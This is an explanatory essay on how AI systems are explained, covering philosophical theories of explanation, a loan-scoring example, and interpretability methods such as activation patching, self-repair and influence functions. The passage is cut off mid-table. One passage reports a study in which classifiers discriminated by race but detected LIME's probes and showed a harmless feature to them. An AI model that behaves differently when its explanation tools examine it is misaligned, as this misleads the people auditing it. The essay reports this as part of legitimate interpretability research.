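# Causal, counterfactual, functional and mechanistic explanations of AI systems, and whether they compete

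## What does it mean to explain what an AI system does?

An explanation of an AI system answers a question about why the system behaved as it did, or how it manages to behave that way. A rejected applicant may ask so as to contest a decision, and an engineer may ask to find out whether a repair will hold. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a set of true statements an explanation. AI researchers have meanwhile built many methods whose output they call explanations, though they do not always mean by the word what philosophers do. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, complained that the word was being used in a new way in machine learning. Most of the methods they reviewed build a simple model that imitates a complicated one, which they considered closer to scientific modelling than to explaining.

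### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loan applications. The program computes a score from the applicant's income, debts, years in work and so on, and refuses every application that scores below a threshold. One applicant gets a refusal and asks why.

The refusal is the explanandum, the thing that needs explaining, and whatever is offered to explain it is the explanans. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the two words their modern use. They defined the explanandum as a sentence that describes the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. The distinction matters because "the program refused the application" and "the program refused the application within two seconds" can describe the same event, yet the applicant's debts help to explain only the first. An explanandum can also be general. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can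 we trust opaque systems?*, point out that some methods in explainable AI explain a single prediction and others the whole model, while some researchers care mostly about patterns in the data that the model has picked up.

Fixing the explanandum still does not fix the question. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treated every explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he identified a why-question with three items:

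Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement the questioner takes to be true. X is the contrast class, which consists of P and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as a reason. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a fact of that sort. In his example, the fact that Eve offered Adam an apple can explain why he ate the apple rather than the pear, but someone who asks why he ate it rather than refusing it wants to know his motives. A why-question also presupposes that P is true and the alternatives are false. If the bank also turned down the applicant's neighbour, the question "why me rather than my neighbour?" has no answer and needs correcting.

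With these distinctions in hand, "why was it refused?" turns out to cover at least five questions:

- Why did the program refuse this applicant and not another? A good answer cites a difference between the two files, such as a larger debt. Anything the two applicants share, including the fact that both of them applied, is no help.
- What would have changed the result? Here the contrast is an approval of the same person's application, and the answer names a change in the file that would have produced one.
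- What is the score for? The bank uses it to sort people by how likely they are to repay. One can know this and have no idea how the program arrives at a number.
- How does the program compute the score? The answer traces the steps that lead from the file to the number.
- How did the program come to compute it in that way? This is a question about history: which past loans the developers used, and what they chose to optimise.

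The first two differ in their contrast, and the last three differ from them and from each other mostly in the relevance relation. Van Fraassen illustrates this with the question of why blood circulates through the body. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissue" are both proper replies. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) recounts that the philosopher Ernest Nagel had similarly thought that why-questions were not all of one type, and had distinguished four patterns of answer: deductive, probabilistic, functional and genetic. A genetic answer describes how an earlier state of a system developed into a later one.

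What an explanation needs to cover also depends on who is asking. Mittelstadt et al. observe that the builders of a decision system want to know whether it works as intended and complies with the law. People affected by its decisions are more likely to ask whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time.

### From laws to causes

For several decades the leading theory of explanation had little to do with contrasts or with who was asking. Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain something is to derive it from laws. On their account, which philosophers call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), an explanation is an argument with this shape:

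C₁, …, Cₖ (statements of particular conditions)  
L₁, …, Lᵣ (general laws)  
Therefore E (the explanandum)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on an explanation. The statement of what is being explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the column drops briefly before it rises. Some of the premises describe the situation, namely that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that someone has put it into hot water. The others are laws about how much glass and mercury expand when heated and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they imply that the glass expands first and makes room, so the mercury sinks, and that the mercury then warms up, expands more than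 the glass did, and rises.

An explanation of this kind could have served as a prediction if someone had put the premises together in time. Hempel and Oppenheim embraced that consequence. They thought the statement that a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out was incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. For them, to say that certain conditions cause an event is only to say that whenever such conditions occur, an event of that sort follows.

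The best-known trouble for the model comes from a flagpole. Let *h* be the height of the pole, *s* the length of its shadow on level ground, and *θ* the angle of the sun above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

With a pole of 10 metres and the sun at 30 degrees, the shadow must be about 17.3 metres long. This derivation meets all four conditions and seems to explain the shadow's length. But the same equation gives *h* = *s* · tan *θ*, so we can also derive the pole's height of 10 metres from the angle and the shadow's length. That derivation meets the four conditions equally well, yet hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height, since the pole is that high because somebody built it that way.

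Logical derivation runs in both directions here but explanation runs in only one, so the model must have left something out. The usual diagnosis is that it left out causation, or had too thin a notion of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon: "the shadow does not cause the flagpole and consequently cannot explain its height". Salmon had a second counterexample, which does not depend on direction. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with the result. Hempel and Oppenheim's own account of causes does not help with either case, because regularities reliably link pill-taking men to non-pregnancy and shadows to poles.

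The flagpole problem also arises for the loan program. Suppose the score rises steadily with income. Then anyone who knows the formula, the score and every other entry in the file can work out the applicant's income. But it would be absurd to say that she earns that much because of her score.

Van Fraassen was not persuaded that the asymmetry lies in the world, and he used a story to argue his case. A French nobleman tells a guest that the shadow of his tower reaches the terrace because of the tower's height, which he chose to honour Marie Antoinette. A housemaid later tells the guest that the tower had to be so high because her master had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset. In her version, a fact about the shadow explains the height. A defender of the causal diagnosis can reply that the vow came before the tower and caused someone to build it, whereas the shadow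 itself caused nothing. That reply looks correct about the order of causes. But the defender then concedes that the housemaid has explained the tower by its purpose, and a trigonometric calculation would not satisfy someone who asks about that purpose.

Most later theories of explanation give causal relations a much larger role than Hempel and Oppenheim did. Philosophers still dispute whether every scientific explanation is causal, and much recent work concerns explanations that seem non-causal.

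### What is inside a neural network

The loan program could be a short list of rules that a bank clerk might check by hand. But the AI systems that puzzle people most are neural networks.

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It computes in layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, and each later layer works on what the earlier ones have produced. In the simplest design, a unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

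*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The weights and the constant are parameters of the network, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The result *a* is an activation, a value computed for a single run, so it changes with the input. (People also use "activation" for the whole list of such numbers at some point in the network.) Keeping parameters and activations distinct clears up much of the confusion about looking inside a network.

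The parameters start out more or less random, and a training algorithm, not a person, adjusts them. The algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

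A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict a large amount of existing text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

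Most current language models contain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to their weights. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a head could carry information from "trophy" forward to "it". Other parts of each layer process each position separately.

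Researchers also speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or a number being even. A feature's vehicle is what carries it in the network. The vehicle may be a single unit, but often it is a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many units that can be strong or weak.

### Why access to every parameter is not yet an explanation

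Suppose the loan program is a neural network and the bank gives the applicant all of its parameters. She can now derive her refusal by running the calculation on her file and getting a score below the threshold.

Under the deductive model, deriving a network's output from its configuration and input may even count as an explanation. Schuster and Boge discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues along these lines, in which the configuration serves as the law and the input as the particular condition. They doubt that a network's configuration is anything like a law, and they add that the proposal is unconnected to what researchers in explainable AI do. Another worry is that an exact copy of a network always predicts the original's output but is just as hard to understand.

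According to Schuster and Boge, networks are opaque for two separate reasons. The first is size. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a person can keep only a handful in mind while working out what follows from them. The second, which would apply even to a small network, is that a weight stands for nothing in particular when training begins, whereas the coefficient of expansion in the thermometer example tells the reader something about mercury. Boge argued in earlier work that weights, biases and activations are merely "adjustable parameters devoid of content". Researchers who search for features are in effect betting that training gives content to at least some patterns of activation, and that they can find out which.

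So explanations have to leave things out, and then they risk being wrong. The usual word for what is at stake is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, as opposed to merely sounding right. Schuster and Boge take over from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard the idea of the trade-off as a minimisation problem. Write *N* for the network and *g* for a simpler description of it. One then looks for the *g* that minimises

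*D*(*N*, *g*) + *λ* · *S*(*g*),

where *D* measures how far the description departs from the network, *S* measures how large the description is, and *λ* sets how much size matters. A complete list of parameters makes *D* zero and *S* hopelessly large. No single value of *λ* is correct for everyone: an engineer who is hunting for a fault will put up with far more detail than a customer who has to decide whether to trust one prediction.

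The choice is harder in practice than the formula suggests, because there is typically no agreed standard for a correct explanation of a given network, so nobody can simply read off *D*. A description may also be close to the network for some inputs and far from it for others. Mittelstadt and his co-authors compare such descriptions to Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineers but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where it breaks down, but someone who receives a simplified model of a loan program usually doesn't know where that model fails, so it can mislead them.

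Peter Railton held that ordinary explanations work by conveying part of an "ideal explanatory text", which contains every causal and lawful detail behind an event. One could similarly treat a network's full parameter list as the ideal explanation and every shorter explanation as an extract from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, an older entry, contains two objections to Railton's idea. An explanation in economics presumably has an enormously complicated physical story behind it, and it is hard to believe that the explanation would get better as it conveyed more of that story. Explanations are also supposed to give understanding, and a text that nobody can take in gives none. The entry leaves open whether a defender could meet these objections. Neural networks make them more vivid. No economist has ever seen the physical story behind a fall in prices,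 but the developers of a language model have its full parameter list on file and still ask why it gave a particular answer.

### Four kinds of explanation

What people offer in place of the full text falls roughly into four kinds.

A causal explanation cites something that made a difference to the outcome, meaning that an intervention on it would change the outcome. An intervention sets one variable directly and affects the outcome only through that variable. In a neural network, the variable might be part of the input, an activation, or the training data.

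A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. An example is "With a smaller debt, you would have got the loan." One can often find such an explanation without examining the program's internal workings.

A functional explanation accounts for a behaviour or component by its role in a larger system or the goal it serves. It may break a complicated capacity into simpler ones that together make it up, or identify the effect for which training reinforced the behaviour.

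A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what they do, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon together. In a language model, the parts could be attention heads, units or directions, and the explanation has to show how they work together to produce the output.

The applicant's fifth question, about how the program came to compute scores as it does, has no kind of explanation of its own. An account of training can serve as a causal explanation that reaches further back in time, and it can also supply the history that some functional explanations need. The distinctions between kinds are unclear in other places too. Schuster and Boge doubt that the philosophers' types of explanation correspond one to one with the methods in AI research, and they suggest that a method that fails to capture a network's causal structure may still provide a functional explanation of the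 network.

Explanatory pluralism is the view that more than one kind of explanation is legitimate and that none replaces all the others. Schuster and Boge adopt a strong form of it for AI, on which several kinds of explanation may fit the same phenomenon and the context decides which is preferable. Explanatory monism is the view that all real explanations are fundamentally of one kind. Much of the twentieth-century debate leaned monist, since its participants generally assumed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that scientific explanations share a single form when described abstractly enough. Monists can disagree about what that form is. Hempel thought it was derivation from laws, and others have thought it was tracing causes. A pluralist can accept that the bank explains the refusal when it tells the applicant what the score is for, and explains it in a different way when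 it shows her how the program computes the score. A monist will ask which of these, if either, is the real explanation, and what the other lacks.

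## What makes an explanation of a network causal?

The philosopher James Woodward traced the asymmetry between a flagpole and its shadow to what people could change. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole's height. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward developed this idea into a theory called interventionism. On his account, X causes Y if, in at least some circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y.

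A lot then hangs on the word "intervention", since someone may change X clumsily and see Y change for an unrelated reason. Suppose an experimenter uses a procedure I to change X and then looks at Y. Woodward required four things of I:

- I causes X to take its new value.
- While I is at work, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- Any effect that I has on Y runs through X.
- I is independent of the other causes of Y, meaning those that affect Y without going through X.

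When researchers toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug, the patients' health can't determine who takes it. The researchers give the rest a placebo because merely swallowing a pill can make people feel better, so without the placebo the coin toss could affect recovery other than through the drug.

The conditions mention causes, so critics have called them circular. Woodward replied that he was not trying to define causation in non-causal terms, and that one can check whether a coin toss meets the conditions without already knowing whether the drug works. His reply seems good enough for people who want to test causal claims, though it leaves open what causation ultimately consists in.

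On this view, explaining Y by X means giving a relationship that shows how Y would have differed if X had differed. The relationship must be invariant, meaning it continues to hold under at least some interventions on X, but it doesn't have to be a law of the kind Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it only until the weight is heavy enough to deform the metal, but this proportionality still explains why a moderate weight stretched the spring by two centimetres. Invariance also comes in degrees. A relationship that holds across many background conditions lets us answer more questions about what would have happened than one that fails when the temperature rises.

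### A network as a structural causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave causal claims of this sort a mathematical form. A structural causal model contains some variables whose values are set outside the model, and an equation for each other variable that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. To compute the effect of do(*X* = *x*), one replaces the equation for *X* with *X* = *x* and leaves every other equation unchanged.

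A very small example has one outside variable, *x*, and three equations:

*a* = *x*  
*b* = 3*x*  
*y* = 2*b*

If *x* is 2, then *a* is 2, *b* is 6 and *y* is 12. Since *y* always equals 6*a*, anyone who observes *a* can predict *y* perfectly. But *a* does not cause *y*. The equation for *y* does not contain *a*, so do(*a* = 0) leaves *y* at 12, while do(*b* = 0) reduces *y* to 0. In Pearl's notation, P(*y* | *a* = 0), the probability of *y* after observing *a* = 0, can differ from P(*y* | do(*a* = 0)).

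These equations already describe a neural network with two internal units. In a full-sized network, the input is the outside variable, each activation is a further variable, and its equation is the weighted sum and fixed function that the unit computes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat a language model's computation this way in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Every equation in a network is known, whereas epidemiologists have to estimate theirs from data and worry about unmeasured causes. Overwriting an activation in memory is close to ideal by Woodward's standards, because it cuts the activation off from its usual causes and can affect the output only through that activation.

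Knowing every equation in a network still leaves causal questions open, because people usually ask about larger units, such as an attention head or a feature. A claim at that level may hold for some inputs and fail for others, even though the equations hold for all of them. (Whether a network's activations match the variables of a simple high-level model is a separate question with its own tests.) Overwriting activations can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. The effect is real, but it may not bear on how the network handles ordinary text.

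### Associated, represented, used

Much of what people offer as an explanation of a network falls short of an intervention on its inner workings. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a popular example. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results:

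*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if word *i* is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and LIME limits the number of words in the formula so that people can read it. The weight *wᵢ* is the importance score of word *i*.

The score is a regression coefficient that measures how strongly the word's presence was associated with the output among the copies. Because LIME deletes words at random, the association carries some information about what deleting a word would do. But the score averages over many altered texts, and it attributes to single words effects that may depend on combinations. It also doesn't describe what happens inside the classifier. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature when they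 detected LIME's altered records. LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless feature.

Probing looks inside a network by using its activations. Researchers collect these on many inputs and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

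A network can contain information that it does not use. In the small example above, a probe could recover *x* perfectly from *a*, even though *a* does nothing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction one of their principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They cite evidence from real networks that models can encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on the property. People can also find structure that training did not put there. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, can look plausible even for a network with random weights. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the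 output changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

The crudest way to do this is ablation, in which an experimenter removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the network performs. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as if it were constant. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the average over a set of inputs, which removes only what varies between them.

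Ablating a component impairs performance if the component matters to the task in any way. Activation patching can test something more specific because it replaces the component's activations with those from a run on another, carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the components that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original prompt helps locate those that handle the language. Like van Fraassen's contrast class, the second prompt specifies the alternative in the question "why this rather than that?"

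*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard activation patching procedure as three runs. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John".
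3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model computes for a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and here the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

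With invented values of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the corrupted run and 0.7 for the patched run, this gives

(0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.2 / 7 = 0.6.

The patch has moved the model 60 per cent of the way from the corrupted result to the clean one.

That does not make the component responsible for 60 per cent of the answer, since the effects of different components need not add up to one. A warning by Heimersheim and Nanda implies that the formula can also mislead. If a patch only breaks the model, leaving the two names equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and the formula gives 3.5 / 7, or 0.5, even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately, which would show whether the logit for "Mary" had risen or the logit for "John" had only fallen.

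The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If an output needs both activations A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone destroys it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not destroy it.

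The results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Earlier researchers had added random noise to the representation of a landmark's name in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They found that the patching effects peaked clearly around layer 16 in the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the name with another landmark's, the peak mostly disappeared. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, but they do not call the earlier result an illusion.

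### The indirect-object study

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study that researchers still use to try out new methods. Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, identifies the indirect object of such sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

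They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes only what a component passes along chosen connections, whereas ordinary patching changes everything downstream of it. Three heads near the end, the "name movers", contributed most of the direct effect favouring the correct name. These heads attend mainly to the indirect object and copy that name. Four other heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, using information from earlier heads that detect the repetition. In the full account, 26 heads in seven classes together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

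To test the account, Wang and colleagues applied mean ablation to every head outside the circuit. The remaining heads achieved 87 per cent of the original logit difference. But a smaller circuit, which left out two of the seven classes of heads, came even closer to the full model's performance. They therefore added a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether performance fell equally in both. It did for randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference.

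They also used the account to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. In Woodward's terms, the result supports a causal claim but also shows a limit to its invariance, because the simple procedure no longer describes what the model reliably does once both names are repeated. The study also left the MLPs alone, and the model could not do the task at all without those after the first layer, so the 26 heads are at most part of the cause.

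### When other heads make up the loss

Wang and colleagues had identified three name movers as the main source of the answer, so they expected the logit difference to collapse when they ablated all three at once. It fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to push the output towards the correct name, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers".

Researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in what the ablated head itself had been adding:

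self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Researchers found this self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from a rescaling step. The model divides its activations by their overall size before computing the output, so when an ablation shrinks that size, the remaining activations count for more.

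The name movers are still causes of the output despite self-repair, in one of two senses that Woodward distinguished. X is a total cause of Y if changing X changes Y once everything downstream has reacted. X is a contributing cause if changing it changes Y along some route while one holds the variables off that route fixed. The ablation correctly measured the name movers' total effect, which was small. They are contributing causes because ablating them would lower the output if one held the backup heads at their normal values. The case resembles the philosophers' stock example of a second assassin who will shoot if the first one doesn't.

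The causal status of the name movers is therefore fairly clear. What the backup heads do is less so. The name suggests that they idle until something breaks. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components are at work all along, pushing against the signal that the ablation removes, so that its removal merely takes away what they were pushing against. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two accounts, since either way the component's contribution rises. They therefore varied the signal in steps, from its normal value (*λ* = 1) through a neutral midpoint (*λ* = 0) to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer (*λ* = −1). A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. What they mostly observed was a straight line,

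*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*,

where *E* is the component's contribution to the correct answer, *own* is the part that does not depend on the signal, and *γ* is a fixed slope. A negative slope means that the component opposes the signal.

The researchers tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a straight line, all with negative slopes. The proportion of negative slopes in the true-or-false task should not be generalised, because the researchers chose components whose outputs visibly concerned truth or falsity. The evidence for a straight line also covers only the range of signal values that occur naturally.

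A result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also fits the idea that backup heads respond to a particular signal. The study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing the 16 closest matches did not bring out the backup heads. Holding the rescaling step fixed made the backup heads easier to pick out, so rescaling does not explain why they stand out.

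Hu and colleagues use self-repair to separate causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component does. Biologists have found the same problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component is supposed to perform and testing predictions that follow only from that operation.

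In the indirect-object study, for example, the heads that detect the repeated name could be passing on either the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences that differed in one respect or the other. Changing the position information produced at least 88 per cent of the drop that came from patching the four heads that steer the name movers. With a different name in the same position, the drop was below 8 per cent. The heads were relevant in either case, but the contrast between the two patches supports the more specific claim that they pass on a position.

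### Causes in training

Every experiment so far kept the network's parameters as they were and changed something during a run. One can also ask why the network has those parameters. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing the button makes the doorbell ring now, whereas the electrician's wiring is the reason that pressing the button rings the bell at all. For a network one can write

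*y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), with *θ* = *A*(*D*, *r*),

where *x* is the input, *θ* the parameters, *A* the training algorithm, *D* the training data, and *r* the random starting point and the order of the examples. A run-time cause is something whose change would alter *y* while *θ* stays fixed. A training cause alters *θ* first. Developers who ask why fine-tuning on insecure code has changed a model's answers to unrelated questions are after a training cause.

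Explaining why GPT-2 small has backup heads also requires looking at its training. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might reward redundancy. No experiment on the finished model could have settled whether dropout was responsible. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may encourage it.

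The direct way to measure what one training example contributed is to remove it and train again, which is hopelessly expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians invented them decades ago, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters *θ̂* that minimise the average loss, meaning the average error, over *n* examples. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight *ε*. Calculus gives the rate at which the best parameters move:

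d*θ̂*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*)

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the error on *z* grows fastest, and *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Removing the example amounts to setting *ε* to −1/*n*. Multiplying the resulting shift in the parameters by the gradient of an output gives the estimated change in that output.

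For example, a model with one parameter, *θ*, might be fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with the loss on each number equal to half its squared distance from *θ*. The best *θ* is the mean, 5, and *H* is 1. The gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the estimated shift from removing it is −4/3, which gives a new *θ* of about 3.67. The true mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimated shift is in the right direction but too small, because the method extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change to the full removal of the example. With a thousand examples, the estimated shift would be too small by only about 0.1%.

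The problems are worse for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one nearby, but developers usually stop training earlier and the loss has many low points. For a large model, *H* is also far too big to compute, so researchers use rough approximations. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates can be badly wrong for deep networks and depend on details such as depth and width. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates often disagree with retraining because they instead approximate how the finished network would change if one pushed it away from an example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same.

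Redundancy is a problem here, as it was with the name movers. If a thousand documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so an accurate influence score for each would be close to zero even if the model learned the fact from them.

Biderman and colleagues also point out that papers on how training examples affect a model often confuse two questions. One is how much an example contributes on average, over many runs in shuffled order, and the other is how much it contributed to this particular model, given the order that actually occurred. The answers can differ without either being wrong, because examples that come late in training affect the final model more than early ones.

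They argue more broadly that a science of AI has to study how training produces behaviour. They think that asking why a finished model gave a certain output is useful for purposes such as compliance but scientifically limited, because the answer applies to one set of weights, whereas an account of training could apply to every model that the process produces. One of their examples is neurons that respond to only a single class of objects, which seemed a promising way to explain how networks classify images until later work found that they hurt performance and were left over from early training. The authors also cite researchers who changed the time at which language models developed an internal representation of syntax, and so confirmed that the representation led to a later jump in grammatical ability.

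The examples support studying training, but they are weaker support for ranking one question above the other. An account of training that held for every language model would not identify which heads carried "Mary" to the output on a given prompt. An engineer who wants to know whether blocking a component will stop a fault also needs an answer about the weights of that particular network.

The two inquiries can also share an experiment. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes his work with a colleague on how small language models come to distinguish the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb". They found attention heads that began to attend to the clarifying word at about the time the model got better at telling the two meanings apart. They then ablated those heads in copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. The ablation had no effect early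 on, because the model had not yet learned the distinction, but later it made the model worse. The effect was weaker in larger models, apparently because other heads were doing some of the same work.

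## What does a counterfactual explanation establish?

"If the applicant had earned more, the bank would have approved her loan" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can simply look and see whether it is true, because she did not earn more. David Lewis gave the best-known account of what makes such statements true in *Counterfactuals* (1973). He asked readers to consider all the ways things could have been, which philosophers call possible worlds, and to order them by how similar they are to the actual world. On his account, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when

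some world in which A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world in which A holds and C does not.

A counterfactual is trivially true if its "if" clause holds in no possible world. Adding a condition to the "if" clause can change whether the counterfactual is true. The bank would have approved the applicant if she had earned more, but perhaps not if she had earned more and also defaulted on another loan. Both statements can be true because the worlds in which she also defaulted are further from the actual world.

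Which world is closest depends on what counts as similar. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, yet a world in which he presses it and the wiring fails is far more like ours than a world devastated by war. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking kinds of similarity. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. Approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little. So the closest world in which the applicant earns more has the same past as ours until shortly before her raise, and then develops by the ordinary laws. In that world, the raise also has its normal effects, such as larger savings.

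Lewis also used counterfactuals to analyse causation. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) traces the idea back to Hume and describes a counterfactual explanation as one that names an alternative event that would have prevented the effect.

### The nearest input with a different result

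Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this way of thinking into a method for explaining automated decisions. Their standard example is "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find such a statement, a computer searches for the input *x′* that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

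Here *x* is the actual input, *f* is the program's output, and *y′* is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises a candidate whose output misses the target. The second measures how far the candidate is from *x*, and *λ* sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

Suppose the bank's program from the earlier example computes

score = 0.04 · income + 0.02 · savings − 0.8 · missed payments,

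with money in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 2.0. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 20 and one missed payment scores 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the bank refuses her. Several changes would have made up the missing 0.8:

| Change | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
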